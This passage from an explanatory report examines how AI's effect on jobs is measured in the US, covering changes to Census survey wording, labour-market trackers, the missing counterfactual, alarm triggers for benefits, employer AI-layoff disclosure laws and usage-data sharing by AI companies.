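Allen found a similar spread in real surveys from the end of 2025. The Census survey found that 18% of firms used AI, and the population survey found that 41% of workers did. An Atlanta Fed survey of executives implied that 78% of employees worked at a firm using AI. Businesses with at least 250 employees make up less than 1% of US firms but have 56% of the employees, and they use AI most. Even within the Census data, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) finds a usage rate of 18% when every firm counts equally and 32% when firms are weighted by their number of employees.

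None of these figures measures how much people use AI. In November 2025, 41% of workers used generative AI for their job, but only 12% had used it every day in the previous week. Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) reports that more than half of workers use AI on fewer than 3% of tasks.

### What a change of wording can do

Until autumn 2025, the Census Bureau asked businesses whether they had used AI in "producing goods or services". A bakery that used a chatbot to write its advertisements could reasonably say no. In November the bureau began to ask about use in "any of its business functions", which would include advertising. Goldschlag, of the Economic Innovation Group, a research organisation, compares the results from September, when 10% of businesses used AI by the old definition, with those from November, when 17.3% did by the new one.

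Measured use then took almost eleven months to rise another 7.3 points, to 24.6% in early October 2026. The new wording had therefore raised the figure by about as much as those months of real growth did.

No single factor, such as 1.73, can be used to join the old series to the new one in all industries. Allen found that the jump ranged from 47% in professional services to 159% in manufacturing. The government shutdown had also stopped the survey for six weeks just before the wording changed. The two wordings never ran side by side, so they can't be compared directly.

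The bureau changed the question again for the round that began on 19 October 2026. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) traces the change to an executive order. The question now uses the term "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this was formerly called AI, and has new examples, such as virtual agents for customer service. Measured use was 24.6% in the last round with the old wording, then 24.2%, then 25.0%.

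The survey's rotation allows a rough check of whether the new name mattered. Businesses in the first two rounds with the new wording had last received the survey 12 weeks earlier, with the old wording. Their measured use rose by 2.4 and 2.6 points over that period. In the four rounds before the change, the 12-week increase ranged from 2.1 to 3.2 points. The rewording therefore had no visible effect, although the unfamiliar name could have lowered reported use while the clearer examples raised it.

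Adoption is easy to nowcast as long as the wording of the survey question stays the same. From November 2025 to early October 2026, using the last published round as the forecast for the next would have given an average error of 0.5 points. Businesses' plans help forecast further ahead. In late 2025, their answers implied that adoption would rise about 4 points in six months, and it had risen 3.3 points by mid-May.

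Small changes in the data still mislead people. In September 2025, a widely shared chart from Apollo, an investment firm, seemed to show AI use among large companies falling from about 14% to 12%. On a broader survey question, AI use among these companies rose from about 30% in February 2026 to about 41% in October.

### Live data on jobs

Payroll and job-advertisement data arrive much faster than official employment figures. ADP, whose records the Canaries study used, now publishes weekly estimates of employment growth, and the job site Indeed tracks advertisements daily. Berger (2026) reports in *High Frequency Labor Market Indicators (9/24)* that in September 2026 Indeed's advertisements rose above their year-earlier level for the first time in almost four years. New benefit claims had been below 200,000 for two consecutive weeks. These are signs of a recovering labour market, but they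 reflect every cause of hiring and layoffs, not only AI.

The California AI-Unemployment Tracker tries to get closer to AI. Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026), in *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)*, sort the state's new benefit claims by how exposed each worker's occupation is to AI. They update the figures monthly, about two weeks after the month ends. The tracker has two versions, one using a score for what AI could do and the other a score for observed AI exposure:

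| Claims from highly exposed occupations, three-month average | August 2026 | September 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential exposure | 52,200 | 49,900 | −4.4% |
| Observed exposure | 71,800 | 65,300 | −9.1% |

The choice of score changes the September level by almost a third. The period also matters, since claims were slightly higher in September alone than in August, even though both three-month averages fell.

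Hyman and colleagues found no statewide surge in claims from exposed occupations through May 2026. Claims did rise among exposed workers with a college education, those in the San Francisco Bay Area and those in technology industries. AI may have contributed, but these groups were also the most affected by the end of the technology hiring boom. The tracker also can't count people who were never hired, and reduced hiring was the main source of the gap among young workers in the Canaries data.

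Sorting occupations by exposure also introduces errors. One common score predicts that 61% of medical secretaries and administrative assistants would use AI, but only 16.8% do. If a hospital chain closed and its secretaries claimed benefits, a tracker based on that score could count them as highly exposed. Measures based on chatbot conversations disagree with survey data and with each other. Bick and colleagues compared their survey with measures based on conversations with Claude, ChatGPT and Copilot, and found that every pair of the four had a correlation below 0.4. One reason is that the classifier usually has no data on the user's occupation. More than 15% of the ChatGPT conversations were classified as editing documents, a task that belongs to occupations employing only 2.4% of workers.

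### No figure to check against

Economists can check a nowcast of unemployment against the official rate within days. If the two keep diverging, they can see that the model is wrong and repair it. They have no comparable check for estimates of AI's effect on jobs.

| Estimate | Later figure that can correct it |
|---|---|
| Output this quarter | The official estimate and its revisions |
| Unemployment this month | The official rate |
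| Share of firms using AI | The next Census round, if the wording stays the same |
| Jobs lost or gained because of AI | None |

The effect of AI on employment is the difference Y(1) − Y(0), where Y(1) is employment with AI and Y(0) is employment without it. Statisticians can count only Y(1). A nowcast estimates Y(1) sooner but doesn't help estimate Y(0), so a faster statistical agency couldn't close this gap.

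The nearest thing to an official count comes from asking firms. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, describes two occasions on which the Census Bureau asked how AI had affected a business's total employment over the previous six months:

| Answer | December 2023 to February 2024 | November 2025 to February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Increased | 2.8% | 2.3% |
| Decreased | 2.6% | 2.0% |
| No change | 94.6% | 95.7% |

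Tabarrok reads this as reassuring, and it is some evidence against widespread layoffs that managers blame on AI. But the percentages are shares of firms, not of jobs. If 23 firms each add one worker and 20 firms each dismiss three, more firms report an increase than a decrease, even though total employment falls by 37. A firm that shrank because a rival used AI to undercut its prices may also answer "no change", since its own use of AI wasn't the cause.

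Executives and employees at similar firms disagree about how AI will affect employment. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the US, Britain, Germany and Australia. On average, the executives expected AI to cut employment at their firms by 0.7% over three years, while employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5%. In 2029 we'll know how many people those firms employ, but we won't be able to tell from that whose forecast about AI was right.

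Attributing a change to AI therefore takes a causal design, such as the comparisons between exposed and unexposed occupations discussed earlier. In California, claims from exposed workers fell by 4.4% on the first measure, but that drop alone doesn't show that AI was doing less harm. If claims from unexposed workers fell by 8% over the same months, exposed workers did worse than unexposed workers. Fast data can show that gap sooner, but it can't show whether AI caused it.

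According to Learn Laws' *Census Bureau Seeks Public Input on Expanded Business Survey* (2026), the bureau proposed in September 2026 to expand its business survey's coverage of AI's economic impact. Firms' answers could show which of them think they have changed their hiring because of AI, and researchers could compare what those firms later do with what similar firms do. But the answers alone would still be managers' guesses about how many people they would have employed without AI.

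## How can policy be made on evidence that ages?

A government that sets a training budget or rewrites its benefit rules has to assume something about AI's effect on work, even if only that next year will look like this one. It can wait for better studies, act on forecasts, choose measures that are easy to reverse, or pass a law now with provisions that take effect only when an indicator crosses a threshold.

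### Wait, forecast or hedge

Waiting for better evidence avoids spending money on a problem that may never occur. Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026) reports that Liya Palagashvili, of the Mercatus think tank, said at a Senate hearing in July that early evidence did not yet show broad job losses from AI. On most subjects, waiting also gives a government a better answer, but by the time it has a precise answer about AI, that answer may be about a model that nobody uses any more.

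Waiting for a study makes sense if its results will arrive before the decision is due, could change that decision, and concern something that outlasts a single AI model. A trial of whether retraining courses get people back into work meets the last condition better than a trial of a chatbot. Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* argues that uncertainty is "no excuse" for failing to help workers today. That is convincing for policies worth having whatever causes the layoffs, such as better unemployment insurance, but much less so for policies whose value depends on AI being the cause, such as a tax on automation.

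Governments that act on forecasts of AI's economic effects must choose between estimates that hardly overlap. *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (AI Frontiers, 2026) reports that published estimates of what AI will add to annual growth over the next decade run from 0.1% to 30%. A government that borrows against a boom that never comes risks a debt crisis, while one that prepares for modest change may face mass displacement with an unemployment system built for ordinary recessions. Anton Korinek's fastest scenario (18% a year) is about 250 times Daron Acemoglu's estimate (0.71% over ten years, or about 0.07% a year). The article puts the difference at 25-fold, but that figure compares Korinek's annual rate with Acemoglu's ten-year total.

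An average of sharply divided forecasts would describe a future that almost nobody expects. It is more useful to test a budget against several scenarios and reject it if it fails badly in any of them. AI Frontiers recommends watching for signs of which forecasters' assumptions hold, such as whether copywriters' wages fall while nurses' wages don't.

The case for reversible measures is that a government can act on weak evidence if it can easily undo the action. A two-year training grant is easier to end than a permanent change to the tax code. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts*, which reviews six bills, favours labour policies that officials can adjust and scale as AI's effects become clearer. But it questions whether the pilots and grants in those bills could grow quickly enough if the effects arrived fast. Some harm also can't be reversed. If a graduate misses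 out on a first job in 2026, a programme that starts in 2029 can't give her back the years of work she lost.

### What is an alarm worth?

Greenspan doubted the official figures in 1996 and was right, but lawmakers can't count on having someone with his judgment in office. A trigger replaces that judgment with a rule that extends benefits or releases funds, without a new vote, when an indicator passes a set level.

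Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI is causing serious displacement, say a million lost jobs within a year. An indicator catches 80% of such cases, but it also gives a false alarm in 10% of the cases without serious displacement. In 1,000 situations like this, we would expect:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious displacement | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| No serious displacement | 90 | 810 | 900 |
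| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

Of the 170 alarms, 80 are real, so the chance of serious displacement after an alarm is 80 ÷ 170 = 47%. An alarm is slightly more likely to be false than true because serious displacement was unlikely to begin with, but it still raises the chance almost fivefold. If there is no alarm, the chance falls to 20 ÷ 830 = 2.4%.

Whether 47% is enough to act on depends on the cost of each error. Let L be the loss from failing to act when displacement is serious, and W the waste from acting when it isn't. Acting is better if p × L is larger than (1 − p) × W, which means that

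p > W ÷ (W + L).

If L is $40 billion and W is $10 billion, the government should act whenever the chance exceeds 20%, so a 47% chance is enough. If W is instead $60 billion, the threshold rises to 60%, and one alarm isn't enough. A second alarm from an independent indicator with the same error rates would raise the chance to 88%. A second indicator based on the same payroll records as the first would add much less.

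The same costs determine where to set the trigger. Suppose the indicator is the gap in employment growth between exposed and unexposed jobs, and L is still $40 billion. The 6-point row is the example above. The last three columns show the average cost of errors in billions of dollars, calculated as 0.1 × share missed × L + 0.9 × false-alarm rate × W.

| Alarm when the gap reaches | Cases caught | False-alarm rate | W = 2 | W = 10 | W = 40 |
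|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 95% | 30% | 0.7 | 2.9 | 11.0 |
| 6 points | 80% | 10% | 1.0 | 1.7 | 4.4 |
| 10 points | 50% | 2% | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.7 |

Cheap responses should start earlier than expensive ones, so a law could have several stages, such as extra staff at job centres at 3 points, longer benefits at 6, and a large wage subsidy at 10.

The error rates are the weak point, because nobody has yet observed a series of AI-driven job crises from which to estimate them. Officials would have to use rates from recessions or trade shocks instead. If the indicator is benefit claims, and AI mostly reduces the hiring of young people who can't claim, the trigger might catch only 40% of crises. The chance of a crisis would then be 31% after an alarm and still 7% without one. A trigger can also go out of date, as a study can, because a new kind of AI may affect people the indicator doesn't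 cover.

### How existing triggers have performed

The US has used automatic triggers in unemployment insurance since 1970. Its Extended Benefits programme gives people who have used up their regular benefits another 13 or 20 weeks, and federal and state governments split the cost (Congressional Research Service, *Unemployment Insurance*). The default trigger uses the insured unemployment rate, which is the share of covered workers receiving regular benefits. The programme starts in a state when this rate, averaged over 13 weeks, is above 5% and at least 120% of its average in the same weeks of the two previous years (People's Policy Project, *States Should Activate Extended Benefit Triggers*, 2021). States can also opt in to a trigger based on total unemployment.

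During the pandemic, the programme switched on in every state except South Dakota. From autumn 2020, it switched off in 33 states and territories while many people were still out of work. California Policy Lab's *Why Extended UI Benefits Were Turned Off Prematurely for Workers* (2021) traces this to the definition of the rate, which leaves out people on extension programmes. Suppose a state has 1 million covered workers and 80,000 of them receive regular benefits, a rate of 8%. Six months later, 45,000 of those 80,000 have used up their regular benefits and moved to an extension. The rate is now 3.5%, so the programme switches off, although 80,000 people are still living on benefits.

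The 120% condition could keep the programme off if AI displaced people slowly. If the insured rate rose from 4.2% to 4.6% to 5.2% over three years, the last figure would be only 118% of the average of the first two.

Members of Congress have proposed better triggers for extending unemployment benefits. Senator Bennet's office (2025) describes a proposal that would add 13 weeks of benefits when state or national unemployment averages 5.5% over three months, or when the national average rises half a point above its lowest level in the past year. The second condition would be met by a sudden shock but never by a steady rise of 0.4 points a year. Blake (2026), in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*, reports that an October bill from Senator Ron Wyden would let benefits last 52 weeks once unemployment reaches 8.5%.

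Unemployment triggers could miss a problem confined to young workers, who are too small a group to move total unemployment much. But a big advantage of these triggers is that nobody has to prove AI caused the layoffs. A levy on firms that replace staff with AI would require that proof.

A trigger also gives politicians a reason to care who produces the number it depends on. President Trump fired the head of BLS in 2025 and accused her, without evidence, of rigging the data (Axios, *Labor Department taps tech giants for AI jobs data*, 2026). If billions of dollars in benefits depended automatically on a BLS figure, the agency's independence would matter even more.

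### Reading one old study for a decision

Suppose a public agency runs a telephone helpline and is deciding whether to buy an assistant that suggests replies to its staff. The best evidence its advisers can find is the call-centre study, with its 15% gain. They could proceed as follows:

1. Identify the model vintage. The study compared a GPT-3 assistant, first deployed in 2020, with no assistant at all.
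2. Ask which mechanism persists. The assistant seems to have helped most by giving newer agents answers they hadn't yet learned. That still applies if people answer the calls and the agency often hires beginners.
3. Judge the likely direction of change. Better models should improve the suggestions and raise the gain. Chatbots that staff already use on their own would reduce the extra benefit of buying an assistant. The gain is probably still positive, but its size is uncertain.
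4. State an expiry condition, so that the estimate doesn't stay in the agency's plans by default.

The advisers should then work out how wrong the estimate would have to be to change the decision. If an agent costs $30 an hour and the assistant costs $1, the purchase pays for itself with a gain of 3.3%, so buying would be right even if the old estimate of 15% were more than four times too high. If the agency instead wanted to cut its staff by 13% because each agent would resolve 15% more issues, the plan would depend on the exact figure, and the study couldn't support it.

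The expiry condition might read: "This estimate expires at the end of 2027, or earlier if the assistant starts to close cases by itself, if most staff already use another chatbot for this work, or if results come out from a trial of a current assistant on a similar helpline." It includes events as well as a date because a supplier could turn the assistant into an agent next month, and the date still applies if nobody remembers to check for those events.

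### When is an old estimate a lower bound?

Officials often assume that because AI has improved, its effect must now be at least as large as an old study found. There is a reasonable argument for this. If a new tool can do everything the old one did, a worker who uses it in the same way should gain at least as much.

The argument holds only if the kind of work, the outcome and the comparison group are the same, and workers don't trust the new tool too much. Even then, the safe figure is the lower end of the confidence interval, after some allowance for publication bias.

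Treating older results as a lower bound works best for what AI can do. If a 2023 model could reliably translate a standard letter, we can assume that AI can still do so in 2026. This works less well for productivity, which also depends on people's habits, and it doesn't work for employment at all. A tool that makes each customer support agent 15% more productive may lead a firm to hire more agents if demand for support grows, while a better tool may replace them. Because these effects on employment have opposite signs, the first tool's effect can't serve as a lower bound for the second's.

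A finding of no effect is especially risky to apply to later AI. The Danish study of pay and hours, whose data end in 2024, is good evidence about chatbots in their first two years. A minister who cited it in 2026 as proof that AI doesn't harm workers would be assuming that newer AI has no larger effect than the chatbots studied, and improvements in AI give us no reason to expect that.

### What the US government can and can't see

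Governments can shorten the delay by collecting better data. Beech (2026) reviewed the US data sources in August for Equitable Growth, a research centre. The review, *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence*, concluded that these sources can't yet show whether AI is changing the labour market.

| Source | Delay or frequency | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
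| Benefit claims | Weekly | Leave out contractors and many others who don't qualify or apply |
| Linked employer–worker records | 4 to 6 months | Give the industry but not the occupation |
| Tax records | 1 to 2 years | Arrive too late for most decisions |
| Annual Business Survey | Yearly | Its AI questions change between rounds |
| O*NET job descriptions | Irregular | About 71 responses per occupation, some data from 2006 |

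The Census Bureau asks firms whether they use AI and holds records that link workers to their employers, but it doesn't connect the two. Connecting them may be the most useful improvement and one of the cheapest. Researchers could then compare hiring and pay at firms that adopted AI with those at similar firms that didn't. Palagashvili asked senators for this link, and for occupations to be added to the wage records that employers already file. AI Frontiers argues that the US has an "attention-allocation problem" rather than a data problem. That may be fair for tracking wages or patents, but Beech's map shows a gap in the data needed to tell whether AI caused a change in hiring.

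The Labor Department promised an AI Workforce Research Hub to study AI's effects on jobs. FedScoop's *Labor Department nears launch of AI workforce hub* (2026) reported in April that the hub would open in "the coming months", and in August Beech still described it as a plan. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Understanding AI's Labor Market Impacts* proposes that the hub link payroll and hiring records from firms such as ADP and Indeed to data on AI use.

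Some changes speed things up, but BLS is moving its state figures on job openings from monthly to annual publication, according to a September notice carried by Newsroom America.

Britain and the EU have similar gaps. Coyle and Poquiz compared two official UK surveys, from 2023 and 2024, and found that about 20% of responding firms in each used or were testing AI. The surveys agreed less on the firms that didn't, with 60% saying AI wasn't applicable to them in one survey and 51% in the other. As of October 2025, Coyle and Poquiz judged such surveys too irregular or too thin to monitor change, and noted that UK and EU statisticians still combined spending on developing software with spending on copies of it. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, surveys firms about AI every year.

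### Asking employers to report AI layoffs

Several US states and members of Congress want employers to disclose when people lose their jobs because of AI. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) describes the state laws, and Senator Hinchey's office (2026) has campaigned for a broader one in New York. Federal proposals include the Clarity Act (MeriTalk, *Bipartisan Senators Unveil Bill Requiring AI Layoff Reporting*), the PREPARE Act (Roll Call), and the AI DATA proposal (summary from Senator Kelly's office, 2026).

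| Measure | Main requirement | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| New York layoff notices | Employers say whether AI played a part | In use since 2025 |
| Connecticut Public Act 26-15 | Layoff notices cover links to AI | In force since October 2026 |
| California SB 951 | Notice of mass layoffs caused by AI, with quarterly state totals | Signed in September 2026, starts July 2027 |
| New York AI Labor Information Act | Private employers report how AI affects their workforce | Awaiting the governor's signature in August 2026 |
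| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | Large companies and federal agencies report AI layoffs, unfilled jobs, hiring and retraining each quarter | Senate bill from November 2025, House version from June 2026 |
| AI Workforce PREPARE Act | New survey questions, a research hub, and disclosure of AI's role in mass layoffs | Senate bill, discussed at a hearing in July 2026 |
| AI DATA proposal | AI questions in the Census business survey every quarter for ten years | Proposed in June 2026 |

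New York's experience is discouraging. Giella reports that no notice cited AI in the first year. Yet the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray and Christmas counted 142,393 US job cuts that employers attributed to AI between January and November 2026, 21% of all cuts. Although the two counts cover different places and kinds of layoff, the contrast is striking. A company may gain from telling investors that AI lets it manage with fewer people but gain nothing from reporting this on a government form.

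Even an honest employer may not know whether AI caused a layoff. For example, a manager might dismiss ten people because sales fell, while the remaining staff keep up with the help of AI. The Congressional Research Service's *The Role of Employer Reports in Understanding Labor Markets* (2026) warns of limits on what employers "can or will report". Layoff reports also leave out people who were never hired, though the Clarity Act would partly address this by asking firms about jobs they left unfilled because of AI.

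### Usage data from AI companies

AI companies can see within hours what people use their systems for. Keith Sonderling, the acting labor secretary, told Axios in August that "the government does not have the data." He said the Labor Department had signed agreements with many technology companies, named OpenAI, Google, Meta and Amazon among those sharing data, and said the findings would be public.

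The *Workforce Transparency Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), a bill from April, would create a legal framework for such sharing. Companies could choose to send the Labor Department totals by type of task, region, age group and period. The information would have to be at least 91 days old, and agencies couldn't treat a company worse for not taking part.

The bill's safeguards would limit what researchers could learn. The department couldn't attribute published data to any company, so readers wouldn't know which model people had used or how capable it was. If a large company joined or left, the totals could shift even if nobody had changed how they worked. Companies also couldn't submit data about particular employers, so researchers couldn't use the data to link AI use to a firm's hiring. At the 2025 pace of releases, 91 days is about the time between two major OpenAI models.

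The companies also have a conflict of interest. They sell AI, and they may prefer figures that show it helping workers rather than replacing them. They can create a misleading picture without falsifying anything, by deciding what counts as "helping", which products to include, and when to stop publishing.

Social media research shows the limits of voluntary access. The outside academics who ran the 2020 experiments on Facebook and Instagram depended on Meta's consent, and the project took five years from its start in 2018 to its first papers. In an essay on the project, Munger quotes an observer who called the arrangement "independence by permission from Meta", and asks whether the law should require such research. He postpones his answer, but his argument that knowledge decays supports a requirement. If outsiders need years to get permission and publish, their results will describe an old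 product. The company can test the current one right away, as Google did in its short trial of a customized Gemini model. A legal duty to publish the results of company tests would shorten the delay more than another round of outside studies.

A company that has to publish its tests may run fewer of them, or choose outcomes that make its product look good. A workable duty to publish would therefore need to specify the outcomes in advance, such as time per finished task, and let auditors see the raw data. Congress has begun to consider compulsory disclosure by AI companies more generally. Gold (2026), in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*, reports on a September measure that the Federal Trade Commission would enforce.

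### New official statistics

Coyle and Poquiz want statistical agencies to change what they measure, and not just how fast. They point out that if statisticians had tracked purchases and sales between industries during the Industrial Revolution, they would have recorded more steam engines and more cotton but missed the factory. Their proposals for AI include:

- recording which AI services firms buy and how much they spend, instead of only whether they use AI;
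- asking workers in labour force surveys which tasks they do, how long these take and what technology they use;
- measuring how long firms take to produce things, since much of AI's benefit may come as saved time;
- setting up data-sharing agreements with technology firms, with rules to protect privacy.

The task questions would reveal changes in work that don't appear in job titles. If a newspaper uses AI to draft routine stories and its remaining journalists mostly check them, the journalists keep the same occupation code even though their work is very different. Purchase records that named the product would also help with ageing evidence, because researchers could then estimate how capable each firm's AI was. Neither the questions nor the records would be enough on their own to show what AI caused.

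Some of these ideas could be put into practice soon. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Improving Federal Survey Data Collection on AI's Workforce Impacts* proposes adding three monthly AI questions to the Current Population Survey, which covers about 60,000 households. It also recommends including AI questions in a long-term study of young Americans that begins collecting data in 2027. Researchers could then follow the same people from their first jobs onwards, but only if the study includes the questions from the start.

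### Privacy, cost and gaming

People tell chatbots about their health and their employers' secrets, so the privacy objection to sharing usage data is serious. Sharing only totals protects people well, but totals are of little use for linking AI use to jobs. It may be better to let approved researchers analyse linked records inside a statistical agency and take out only the results. The Census Bureau already links workers to employers through Social Security numbers, so it has experience with records at least as sensitive as these.

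The burden on firms is a stronger objection to new surveys than to linking records the government already holds, which requires no extra work from firms. Every extra survey question takes time to answer, and response rates are already falling. Quarterly reporting would burden small firms most, which is a good reason to limit such requirements to large companies.

The hardest objection to answer is that firms would game their reports. They would blame layoffs on the economy if reporting an AI layoff led to a levy, and on AI if it led to a retraining subsidy. Penalties for false reports wouldn't help much, because nobody can prove how many people a firm would have employed without AI. A government could still collect employers' reports for research but tie its policy triggers to figures that a firm can't change by relabelling a layoff, such as the number of people under 25 in work.
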